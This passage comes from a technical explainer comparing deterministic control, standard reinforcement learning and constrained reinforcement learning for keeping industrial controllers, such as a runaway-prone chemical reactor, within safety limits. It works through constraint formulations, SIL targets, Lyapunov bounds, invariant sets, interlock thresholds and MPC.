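# Safety in learned industrial controllers: deterministic bounds, standard reinforcement learning and constrained reinforcement learning compared

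## The plant, its layers of protection and the three kinds of controller

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads sensors on a plant and adjusts valves, heaters or motors to keep the plant running as its operators intend. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that the controller follows, either by hand or from a mathematical model. A learned controller follows a rule learned from data or simulation, most often by reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that try actions, score the results and adjust the rule towards higher scores. Learned controllers can perform better on plants that are hard to model, but it is difficult to show that they are safe, because no engineer chose the rule and good behaviour in training is weak evidence about situations that training did not include.

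### A control loop, and a reactor to try it on

One example of a plant is a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat, with cooling water running through a jacket around it. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the plant at a given moment, here mainly the temperature. A sensor provides a *measurement* of the state, which may be noisy or late. The *setpoint* is the temperature the operators want. The *action* is how far the cooling valve is opened, and a *disturbance* is anything else that changes the temperature, such as a warm batch of feed.

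*Systems Engineering and Process Control* (2016), a set of lecture notes from Lund University, uses a thermostat as its first example. The thermostat compares the measured temperature with the desired one and sets the heater from the difference. This is feedback, and it closes the loop because each action changes the temperature, which then affects the next action. An open-loop controller does not measure the result. According to the notes, open-loop control is useless on an unstable plant, while feedback can stabilise one with only a rough model of the plant.

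The reactor in the examples obeys one equation, applied once a minute:

x′ = 1.1x − u + w

Here x is the deviation of the temperature from its normal setpoint in °C, and x′ is the deviation a minute later. The cooling adjustment u ranges from −2 to 2. At u = 2, extra cooling lowers the next reading by 2 °C. At u = −2, the valve closes partway, which raises the next reading by 2 °C. The disturbance w can take any value between −1 and 1, and the controller does not receive its value in advance. The safety limit is 15 °C above or below the setpoint.

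The factor 1.1 makes the plant dangerous. Thermal runaway begins when a reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes, according to *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The surplus heat warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. HSE's rule of thumb is that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, whereas heat loss through a jacket rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. In the equation, each minute adds a tenth of the existing deviation. This straight-line approximation understates the danger far from the setpoint. By the rule of thumb, a reactor 15 °C too hot produces heat almost three times as fast as normal.

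With u = 0 and no disturbance, a deviation of 1 °C doubles about every seven minutes and passes the limit after 29 minutes. With a steady disturbance of +1, a reactor that starts exactly at its setpoint crosses the limit in ten minutes. Deviations below the setpoint also grow, because a cooler reactor makes less heat and so cools further. Unreacted feed can then build up and react all at once later.

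The reactor can also be unsafe while it is still inside the limit. Suppose it is at 14 °C and the controller applies full cooling. If the disturbance stays at +1, the next readings are 14.4, 14.84 and 15.32 °C. The last reading is over the limit despite full cooling, because the cooling started too late.

### PID, MPC and the vocabulary of RL

PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control computes the action from the error, the gap between measurement and setpoint. It sums three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. On the reactor, the proportional term alone might be u = 0.5x, which reduces the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.6, so small deviations shrink. A steady disturbance of +1 would still leave the temperature 2.5 °C too high, and the accumulated-error term is there to remove this remaining error. *Optimizing Operation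 Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers because most processes run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough. Far from a steady state, the theory behind PID is no longer well founded.

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model of the plant, such as the equation above. At every step, it searches for the sequence of actions over a fixed horizon that minimises a predicted objective function within the stated limits. It applies only the first action, then measures again and repeats the search. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, traces the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up. The extra computation can improve control. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control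 on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on a simulated distillation column, linear MPC beat PID loops with fixed setpoints in all five scenarios at the normal operating point.

RL has its own terms for the same loop. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. A *reward* is a score for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Control engineers minimise a cost instead, but *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats cost as the negative of reward. For the reactor, a reward of −x² per minute would work. Training begins with more or less random actions, so it usually takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the plant would respond, rather than on a real reactor.

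Control engineering and RL model uncertainty differently, and the difference matters for safety. Control engineers, as Vernade and colleagues describe them, write the next state as a fixed function of state and action plus a disturbance. RL researchers write it as a probability distribution. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small reactor in which high coolant flow lowers the temperature with 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10%. It is natural to analyse the worst case when a disturbance has a known bound, and averages when the next state is modelled as a distribution. Much of the disagreement about safe RL starts from this difference.

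### The layers around the controller

The controller is only the innermost of several defences. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from an equipment maker, lists these defences from process design and basic control outward to automatic shutdown, relief valves, dikes and emergency response.

Basic control keeps the plant within its normal operating range. When it fails to, an alarm sounds and an operator has to act. Operators are not very reliable in this role. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical failure rate of one in ten demands for a well-designed system, and one in a hundred as the best that anyone should claim.

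Interlocks are the next layer. Plant engineers often use this name for two functions that HSE separates. A trip forces a safe action, such as shutting off the feed, when a measurement passes a set value. An interlock in the narrow sense blocks a command from an operator or the control system that could start a hazard. In the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant that is unstable without control, the interlock logic stops the whole plant at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C (Alhazmi, 2026, *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*).

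A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. It is separate because a fault in the control computer must not disable the protection against that fault. The layers beyond it use no software. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. For first estimates, AIChE (the American Institute of Chemical Engineers) assumes that a relief valve fails once in every hundred times it is needed, although published figures range from one in ten to one in 100,000. A bund or dike catches whatever escapes.

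The outer layers limit the harm that a learned controller in the innermost layer can do, but they sometimes fail, and a bad controller makes them necessary more often. HSE therefore wants designers to count the failures of ordinary control systems wherever those failures raise the demand on the safety system. Suppose that a new controller raises the number of excursions needing an operator from one a year to ten. If the operator misses one in ten, the layers beyond the operator are needed once a year instead of once a decade.

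The layers also have to stay in place to protect the plant. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists the bypassing of safety processes as a significant risk of bringing AI into plant control.

### Setpoints or valves

The effect of a learned controller's errors depends heavily on where it connects to the plant. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) identify four options for heating and ventilation plant: RL can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, drive the actuators directly, work with MPC, or choose the setpoints that ordinary loops then follow. Driving the actuators requires the most authority, but they observe that even then a conventional layer usually remains underneath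 to correct actions that break equipment limits.

Suppose a learned controller operates the reactor's valve and makes the worst possible mistake, which is to hold u = −2. Starting from the setpoint, the temperature crosses the limit in six minutes, even without a disturbance.

Now suppose the proportional rule still controls the valve and the learned controller chooses only a setpoint r, within 3 °C of normal. The rule becomes u = 0.5(x − r), so x′ = 0.6x + 0.5r + w. The last two terms together never exceed 2.5 in size. If the deviation is at most 6.25 °C now, it is at most 0.6 × 6.25 + 2.5 = 6.25 °C a minute later, and the same bound holds at every later minute. The limits on u do not change this result. The deviation therefore stays well within 15 °C even if the learned controller chooses setpoints at random or chooses the worst ones allowed.

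This protection comes from the narrow band and the sound loop beneath it. If the learned controller could choose setpoints 15 °C away, the same loop could steer the reactor across the limit. Gain tuning carries a similar risk. With a proportional gain of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the growth factor is 1.05 and the reactor still runs away.

Alhazmi tested the setpoint arrangement on the Tennessee Eastman plant, with large reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) as supervisors. The models could move setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, or start approved procedures, but they could not adjust valves directly. Every proposal had to pass fixed checks, and setpoint moves and loop changes also had to pass a six-hour simulated run. The models stabilised almost every disturbance that had tripped the plant under a reduced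 version of the ordinary control. However, they also intervened in upsets that would have corrected themselves, and in some cases a series of moves destabilised the liquid level in a downstream vessel, which checking proposals one at a time does little to prevent.

### Three approaches and the usual claims for them

Deterministic control uses a fixed rule or a model-based calculation that engineers designed, such as PID, MPC or an interlock. The usual claim is that it is bounded but rigid. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes roughly this claim, saying that control theory starts from a given model and provides guarantees for known operating conditions, but that its robust versions tend to perform poorly because they prepare for the worst case. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) criticizes PID as rigid and often insufficient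 for nonlinear processes with several inputs, yet keeps a PID controller in the final design for its reliability. Calling a PID loop bounded is justified only if someone has worked out a bound for it.

Standard RL maximises expected reward and has no separate safety constraint. The claim is that it is adaptive but unbounded. "Adaptive" applies loosely, because engineers can freeze a policy when training ends, after which it no longer adapts. "Unbounded" means that training supplies no proof that the controller will stay within the limit, not that it will break it. Bloor and colleagues state that standard algorithms do not guarantee that a policy respects operating limits, either during training or afterwards. Under the reward −x², one minute at 16 °C is penalised as much as 256 minutes at 1 °C, with no extra penalty for crossing 15 °C. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical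 Processes* (2026) makes the same point about rewards in general, that a better score does not ensure a safe or robust controller.

Constrained RL adds safety limits to the training problem. People usually consider it safer than standard RL and more flexible than deterministic control. The standard formulation assigns a cost to unsafe states and caps the expected total cost. Bloor and colleagues doubt that this is enough for process plants, where limits typically must hold at every time step, during both training and operation.

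All three claims generalise about large families of methods. The comparison below tests them against what can be proved with each approach, how finished controllers behave on the same plant, and what a safety assessor will accept.

### How far constrained RL is heuristic

Critics often call constrained RL heuristic, meaning that no proof shows that every state the plant visits respects the limits. This is true of the best-known methods. Constrained policy optimization enforces its limits approximately at each policy update, and Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty on violations during training. According to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), both constrain an expectation. If the limit is an average of one minute a day above 15 °C, a reactor can spend 99 days without exceeding that temperature and then 100 minutes above it on the next day, which may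 destroy it.

Other methods have proofs, but the proofs guarantee different things. Some methods tighten the limits during training so that the policy respects the real limits with a stated probability. *ProSh* (2025) aims to give provable probabilistic guarantees without a known model of the plant. Its limit applies to expected cost, so its proof does not rule out violations. In a small example with a cap of 0.5, the best policy takes a risky first action that a hard safety rule would have blocked.

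HardNet, which *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* also covers, goes furthest by adding a final layer that forces the neural network's output to satisfy given linear constraints, whatever the training produced. On the reactor, the constraint u ≥ 1.1x − 14 would keep the next reading at or below 15 °C for every allowed disturbance. Writing this constraint requires knowing the growth factor and the disturbance bound, as a deterministic design does. The constraint also covers only the next minute. Once the reactor has reached 15 °C, it requires u to be at least 2.5, but the valve can give only 2.

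## Writing a safety requirement that a guarantee can meet

HardNet's constraint failed on the reactor because it covered only the next minute, while the hazard takes several minutes to develop. A usable requirement specifies what must stay within limits, for how long, under which disturbances and with what tolerance for failure. The tolerance is easy to leave vague, since "99% safe" can describe either a reactor that spends 14 minutes of every day above its limit or one that exceeds the limit on one day in a hundred.

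### From a hazard to a limit

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, use the example of a flare drum, a vessel that receives gas from equipment that must be depressurised. The hazardous event is that the drum's outlet stays closed when it should open. When the measured pressure reaches a set value, a safety valve must open the outlet. If the valve fails to do so, a mechanical element opens at a slightly higher pressure.

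For the reactor, the hazard is thermal runaway, the variable is the deviation x, and the requirement is −15 ≤ x ≤ 15. Plants with several variables need a limit for each, and sometimes a combined limit, such as a lower permitted pressure at higher temperatures. The limit applies to the true temperature, so if the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 °C, the measured deviation has to stay within ±14.5 °C.

The plant's equation determines how much time there is to react. If the reactor starts at 5 °C, the disturbance stays at +1 and the controller does nothing, the next readings are 6.5, 8.15, 9.97, 11.96, 14.16 and 16.57 °C, so the temperature crosses the limit in the sixth minute. But full cooling has to start by the third minute, because it can hold the reactor against that disturbance only up to 10 °C. Above that temperature, the reaction adds more than 1 °C a minute. If a faulty controller holds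 the valve at u = −2, the readings are 8.5 and then 12.35 °C, which leaves one minute to start full cooling, so an operator cannot be the protection against that fault.

A requirement may also include a deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of run-time safety filters, defines a safety property as one whose violation can always be detected from a finite record. A requirement to return to within 3 °C of the setpoint in 20 minutes fits this definition, but a requirement to return to the setpoint eventually does not, because no finite record can prove that it was violated.

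### Five ways to state the same limit

Let c be 1 in any minute when the reactor is outside its limit and 0 otherwise, and let a run last T minutes.

| Form | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, all bounded disturbances | c = 0 in every minute, if w is always in [−1, 1] | Violations when w leaves that range |
| Probability per step | P(c = 1) ≤ δ in each minute | Frequent violations over a long run |
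| Probability over a run | P(c = 1 in at least one minute) ≤ δ | Any number of violations in a fraction δ of runs |
| Expectation over a run | E[sum of c over T minutes] ≤ ξ | Long violations, if they are rare enough |
| Hourly rate | Expected dangerous failures per hour < λ | Failures of any severity, if they are far enough apart |

The first row is a hard constraint. The constrained Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model in constrained RL, uses the expectation form.

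Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common forms of safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One is a strict budget, such as a rule that no batch may spend more than ten minutes above 12 °C. They show that such a budget is equivalent to a limit at every step, provided the controller tracks how much of the budget remains. In this example, the controller must keep the batch at or below 12 °C once the ten minutes are used up.

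Several of their forms require a limit to hold with probability 1. This differs from the worst-case form because it depends on the probabilities assumed. If the simulator only draws w between −0.5 and 0.5, a policy can be safe with probability 1 in simulation and still fail at w = 1.

### Which form implies which

A controller that meets the worst-case form of the requirement also meets every form based on probability or expectation, as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. The worst-case form also rules out dangerous failures caused by the policy's choices, but not those caused by a broken sensor or valve.

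A limit on the chance of a violation over a whole run also applies to each step. A tolerance of δ per step guarantees only Tδ over a run of T steps, because by Boole's inequality the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses this inequality to choose tolerances for single steps that add up to the tolerance for the run. A 1% tolerance for the reactor over a year then allows a chance of at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per minute. If the chance per minute stays constant and the run never ends, a violation is practically certain eventually, so a probabilistic requirement needs a stated duration.

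Tolerances also add up when a filter renews them at every step. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%, and a policy meets this requirement if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A filter that checks only whether the requirement can still be met from the current state onward permits the risky action every time, so the overall chance of reaching a bad state can be well over 10%.

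Wachi and colleagues prove, again with Boole's inequality, that the probability of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violations. An expected 0.01 violations a day therefore means at most a 1% chance of a violation on a given day. The cap used as an example earlier, an average of one minute a day above the limit, gives a bound of 100%, which is uninformative. A small probability also does not imply a small expectation. If the reactor spends one day in a hundred entirely above its limit, the daily probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected time above the limit is 14.4 minutes a day.

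A requirement on the time average is weaker still. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the run. This is easier to train on, but the paper notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for a safe run. A reactor can be "99% safe" by this measure and still violate its limit every day.

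Discounting can weaken a safety guarantee in a less visible way. RL algorithms usually multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect. Without discounting, a suitable cap on the expected number of violations guarantees a violation probability of at most δ over the run. With discounting, and the cap scaled to match, the bound rises to δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵗ over the run. For a one-day run of 1,440 one-minute steps and γ = 0.999, κ is about 2.2, so an intended 1% becomes 2.2%. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, κ is about 130,000 and the bound is useless, because a violation in the last minute has a weight of only five ten-millionths. A tighter cap fixes this in principle, but Mestres and colleagues found that some discounting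 worked better in their experiments, so readers need to know γ and the length of the run to judge such a guarantee.

### From probabilities to hourly rates

Suppose the chance of a violation is one in a million per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes. If the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^525,600 ≈ 41%.

Boole's inequality, which does not require the minutes to be independent, puts the chance of an excursion in a year at 53% at most. The true figure may be far lower, because a reactor that is too hot now will probably still be too hot in a minute. If every excursion lasts 100 minutes, the same chance per minute gives a yearly chance of about 0.5%. The expected time above the limit is half a minute a year however long excursions last.

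Safety standards define their requirements in terms of failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its version for the process industry, have two scales for the safety integrity level (SIL). One is for functions that act on demand, such as a trip, when demands come no more than once a year, and the other is for functions that keep the plant safe continuously as part of normal operation. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, and Lundteigen and colleagues give the same bands. The last column below converts the hourly rates.

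| SIL | Probability of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

IEC 61511 permits either scale for functions that act on demand more than once a year. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, it offers no guidance on which to choose.

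A controller that is the only thing keeping the reactor below its limit would be rated on the hourly scale. An expected 0.01 violations a day is 0.01/24, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If each violation is a dangerous failure, that is about 40 times the upper edge of SIL 1, the least demanding band. A rate of one in a million per minute is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still six times that edge. SIL 1 allows at most about one dangerous failure in 11 years, so a policy that is safe on 99% of days would not meet it, though it might look good in a benchmark.

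Other layers of protection can relax the target. In King's case study, also of a flare drum, the hazardous event may happen at most once in a million years. If the safety function fails, a bursting disc and a rupture-pin valve each still have a 1% chance of failing, and a further factor of 0.2 applies. The function may therefore fail at most 10⁻⁶/(0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is SIL 1. The function faces 22 demands a year, and treating it as a low-demand function would have led to SIL 2 and a more expensive design.

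King's formula also shows how a poor controller can make hazardous events more frequent even when the trip behind it is unchanged. Suppose the trip fails dangerously once in 25 years on average and engineers test it every year. With one demand in ten years, the hazardous event happens about once in 500 years. If a learned controller pushes the reactor to the trip point 0.01 times a day, or 3.65 times a year, the formula gives 0.04 × (1 − e^(−3.65/2)) = 0.034 events a year, or one in about 30 years.

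### When a violation counts as a dangerous failure

These conversions from violations to SIL bands assume that each violation is a dangerous failure, which is often false. exida's *Dangerous failure* defines the term as a component failure that prevents a safety function from achieving a safe state when required. IADC's *Dangerous Failure*, which reproduces the ISO/TR 12489 definition, adds that the term depends on the safety action the system has to perform, so it does not apply to an item on a shelf. A controller's violation can count as a dangerous failure if the controller has been assigned the safety function of keeping within that limit and crossing the limit leads to the hazard without anything else failing. If a separate trip would still stop the runaway, the violation is a demand on the trip.

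The unit of counting also matters, because an RL algorithm that adds up a cost every minute counts a 30-minute excursion as 30 violations, even though it is one failure.

A constant hourly rate also assumes that failures occur at random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes this assumption explicit for an emergency braking system that relies on image recognition, treating each wrong response as a random failure with a constant probability, given randomly drawn images. It identifies consistent failure as the worst case. A frozen policy is prone to consistent failure. If it mishandles warm feed, it will probably mishandle every warm batch, so the failure rate will depend as much on the feed the plant buys as on the policy.

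Counting violations can miss dangerous failures as well. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* describes a gas detector with a stuck bit that makes it read 1% too low. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a fault that makes the safety function less likely to work when required is dangerous, even if no gas has leaked. The article calls the case arguable because the error is within the detector's stated accuracy of 2%. On the reactor, a temperature sensor that drifts several degrees low has failed dangerously from the day it drifts, though months may pass before a violation is logged. The definitions may also change. Voting on the first part of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, but the 2010 edition is still the published one.

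### Safety in training and safety in operation

Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements by whether the limits must hold on average or at every step, and by whether they apply during training or only to the finished policy. They consider that process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, both during training and in the finished policy. Standard constrained RL mostly ensures only that the finished policy meets the limits on average.

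The survey by Wachi and colleagues supports this. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the plant under a cap on expected cost, their table lists only one, DOPE, as having guaranteed safety during training. Constrained policy optimization and the usual Lagrangian methods have no safety guarantee during or after training. Guarantees that cover both phases are much more common among methods that impose a limit at every step. Learning from recorded data is safe during training because the algorithm never acts on the plant. Training in a simulator is safe for the same reason, as long as the policy doesn't continue learning on the real reactor.

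Even a proof that covers training may guarantee less than a plant needs. Mestres and colleagues bound how far each successive policy can exceed its limit, with a small probability that the bound fails at each update. These probabilities add up, so 1,000 updates at 10⁻⁵ each leave 99% confidence that the bound held throughout. But the limit may itself apply to the probability of a violation. If each update uses 100 one-day runs and every policy violates the constraint on the permitted 1% of days, training includes about 1,000 days with a violation even though the guarantee has held, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a reactor.

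### The assumptions to write beside the guarantee

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues conclude that certifying a learned controller requires declaring its permitted operating range and reporting its violations in the same terms as the guarantee. They mention a power-grid method whose largest remaining voltage violation was about 1% of the nominal voltage. This is within the usual operating band of ±5% but still violates the constraint the method was meant to enforce, so whether it counts as a failure depends on which limit the requirement specifies.

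The first assumption is the model. If the reactor's growth factor is 1.12 instead of 1.1, full cooling can hold it against the worst disturbance only up to 8.3 °C, not 10 °C. The disturbance bound matters even more, since at w = 1.5 the limit drops to 5 °C. A probabilistic guarantee also requires stating how the disturbances are distributed and whether they are independent. Goodall assumes independent draws from a known, bounded range, but a warm batch of feed can disturb the reactor in the same direction for an hour.

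The guarantee should also state the largest sensor error it covers and its assumption that the valve moves as commanded. Hardware failures limit how much safety any proof about the policy can provide. Lundteigen and colleagues use illustrative but realistic dangerous failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour for a sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. These add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so a flawless policy running on such hardware without backup components would still reach only SIL 1.

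The timing part of a requirement states how old a measurement may be and how soon the action must follow. If the reactor is at 9.5 °C and the disturbance is at +1, one minute without cooling raises the temperature to 11.45 °C, where full cooling can no longer hold it. If a limit is checked only once a minute, the guarantee also doesn't cover the time between checks.

The last assumption is the operating range, including the states a run may start from. Goodall's proof requires every run to begin inside a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The reactor's equation describes small deviations from one setpoint, for one recipe, so a guarantee derived from it does not cover a cold start, a new product or a changed catalyst.

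## Building a controller with deterministic bounds

An engineer who knows the growth factor, the disturbance bound and the valve's range can work out by hand what a controller guarantees for the reactor. The calculation for larger plants requires a computer, but the reasoning is the same.

### A proportional rule and its clipped output

The rule u = 0.5x turns the reactor's equation into x′ = 0.6x + w. If the deviation is at most 2.5 °C now, it is at most 0.6 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.5 °C a minute later. The same calculation applies to every later minute, so a reactor that starts within 2.5 °C of its setpoint stays there as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. A constant disturbance of +1 produces a steady error of 2.5 °C, so no smaller bound would hold.

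When the deviation exceeds 4 °C, the rule's output exceeds the valve's maximum of 2, so the controller clips it to 2. This does not affect the 2.5 °C bound, because the rule's output never exceeds 1.25 inside that band. Clipping does slow recovery from larger deviations. Starting from a deviation of 9 °C with a disturbance of +1, an unlimited valve would reduce the deviation to 6.4 °C in one minute, but the real valve needs 19 minutes to bring it below 4 °C.

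Clipping can do more harm when the controller has an accumulated-error term, as a PID controller does. Suppose the rule becomes u = 0.5x plus 0.1 times the sum of all deviations so far. Without valve limits, this loop is stable and removes the steady error. With the real valve limits, if the reactor starts 9 °C above the setpoint and the disturbance is +1, the valve gives full cooling while the sum grows to about 150. The temperature returns to the setpoint after about 24 minutes, but the accumulated-error term is still 15 units of cooling, so full cooling continues and the reactor is more than 15 °C too cold after 34 minutes.

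Engineers call this windup, and the usual remedy is to restrict the accumulated error while the valve is at its limit. *C21 Model Predictive Control*, Cannon's Oxford lecture notes (2023), describes one such scheme as easy to implement but with no guarantee of stability or performance and no obvious extension to plants with several inputs. Another option is to set the gains low enough that the valve never reaches its limit, but this made the response very slow in Cannon's example.

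A PID rule has no term for the 15 °C limit, so the bound comes from analysing the whole loop. That analysis needs a model, even though the controller runs without one. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) likewise describes PID as a practical choice for a poorly understood plant, but says that verifying it requires a model accurate enough to support the guarantee.

### Lyapunov functions

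On a plant with several state variables, tracking a band for each one becomes unwieldy. A Lyapunov function replaces these bands with a single number, similar to a measure of stored energy. For a given controller and target state, the function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases from one step to the next. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the state converges to the target.

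For the reactor under u = 0.5x, V = x² works. Without a disturbance, x′ = 0.6x, so each minute V falls to 36% of its previous value. For a linear loop with several states, x′ = Mx, the usual candidate is V = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix (one that makes V positive for every x except zero). V strictly decreases if MᵀPM − P is negative definite, which a computer can check. The reactor has a single state, with M = 0.6 and P = 1, so MᵀPM − P = 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, which is negative as required.

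With a disturbance, V can rise near the setpoint. With clipping at the valve's limits, V is certain to fall only when the deviation is between 2.5 and 10 °C. The matrix check leaves out these limits, so it wrongly suggests that V falls at every deviation above 2.5 °C and that the reactor returns to the 2.5 °C band from any temperature.

El Mabsout's example is an oven, and the Lyapunov function is the distance from the desired temperature. The controller is a constant heater setting, and the proof works because an oven that is too hot cools by itself. On the reactor, the same function would grow by 10% a minute under a constant valve setting.

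Finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant takes skill, and Vernade and colleagues note that no general method exists. For linear plants, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) provides one. LQR minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions over time. The lowest achievable sum from each state is itself a Lyapunov function, because it falls at every step by that step's term. With equal weights, LQR gives the reactor the rule u ≈ 0.70x, with V ≈ 1.77x² and a tighter bound of about 1.7 °C.

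### The largest invariant set

Each of these bounds applies to only one rule. It is also useful to know how close to the setpoint any rule could guarantee to keep the reactor.

If the reactor is at the upper edge of a band, with deviation c, the controller's strongest response is full cooling, u = 2. Under the worst disturbance, w = 1, the next deviation is 1.1c − 1, which stays inside the band only if c is at most 10 °C. The same argument works on the cold side, so |x| ≤ 10 is an invariant set. In general, the set's half-width is the valve's limit minus the disturbance bound, divided by the growth factor minus one, which here is (2 − 1)/(1.1 − 1) = 10.

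No larger set works. If the reactor is at 10 + d °C, with d > 0, and the disturbance is +1, full cooling leaves it at 10 + 1.1d °C a minute later. While the disturbance stays at +1, the excess over 10 °C therefore grows by at least a tenth every minute, whatever the controller does. Even under full cooling, a reactor that starts at 12 °C crosses 15 °C in the tenth minute.

To stay below the upper edge, the controller needs 1.1x − u + 1 ≤ 10, or

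u ≥ 1.1x − 9.

The lower edge gives u ≤ 1.1x + 9. A controller that always meets both conditions keeps the reactor within 10 °C indefinitely, no matter how it chooses its actions.

| Deviation now | Least u that keeps the next reading at or below 10 °C |
|---|---|
| 6 °C | −2 (any valve position is safe) |
| 8 °C | −0.2 |
| 9 °C | 0.9 |
| 10 °C | 2 (full cooling) |
| 11 °C | 3.1 (more than the valve can give) |

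The clipped proportional rule meets both conditions for any gain of 0.2 or more. A gain of 0.15 is too low because it gives only 1.5 at 10 °C, where the reactor needs 2. The controller with windup broke the lower condition at −7.4 °C, where u could be at most 0.8 but the valve was at 2. At that point the reactor was still four minutes from crossing the limit and could have been kept within it.

Between 10 and 15 °C, the reactor is within its limit, but no controller can guarantee its recovery. Recovery may still be likely. At 12 °C, for example, full cooling lowers the temperature as long as the disturbance is below 0.8. A log that records only violations of the 15 °C limit would not show that the reactor had entered this range, where its safety depends on the disturbance staying small. The HardNet constraint failed because its bound was set at 15 °C instead of 10 °C, the highest temperature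 at which a controller can guarantee safety.

### Where an interlock has to trip

An interlock threshold guarantees only that the plant receives the safe action when the measurement passes the threshold and the hardware works. Whether the plant stays within its limit depends on how far it can overshoot the threshold before the action starts and on what the action does.

An interlock that applies full cooling at 14 °C acts too late, as shown earlier. Between two readings, a faulty controller holding u = −2 can take the reactor from just below a threshold θ to 1.1θ + 3. This has to be at most 10 °C, so θ can be at most 6.36 °C, less than half the safety limit. The setpoint scheme described earlier never exceeds 6.25 °C, so an interlock at 6.3 °C would never interrupt it needlessly if the sensor were exact. With a sensor error of up to 0.5 °C, the threshold has to drop to about 5.8 °C, and false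 trips become possible.

The safe action also has to remain safe for as long as it lasts. If full cooling stays on after the interlock trips at 6.4 °C and the disturbance turns to −1, the next readings are 4.0, 1.4, −1.4, −4.6, −8.0, −11.8 and −16.0 °C, and the reactor crosses its lower limit in seven minutes. The interlock therefore needs a release condition, or a different action such as shutting off the feed. But shutting off the feed changes the plant, so proving that action safe requires another model that covers the unreacted material already in the tank.

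A temperature threshold also proves nothing about pressure, or about any other hazard that can develop while the temperature looks normal.

### Planning ahead with MPC

Model predictive control includes the limits in its calculation. On the reactor, a controller with a ten-minute horizon would use the equation, with w = 0, to find the ten actions that give the lowest total of x² + u², subject to −2 ≤ u ≤ 2 and −15 ≤ x ≤ 15 at every step. It would make a new plan every minute.

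This controller is not yet safe, even with a perfect model. In Cannon's example, the plant has two states, the action is limited to ±1 and the horizon is two steps. The controller performs well from the starting point (0.5, −0.5), but from (0.8, −0.8) the plant is unstable, even though the optimisation has a solution at every step. The predictions assume that a linear rule takes over after two steps, but the optimisation does not check that this rule keeps the action within its limit. *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control* (Berberich and Allgöwer, 2024) notes that too short a horizon can even destabilise a plant that was stable without control.

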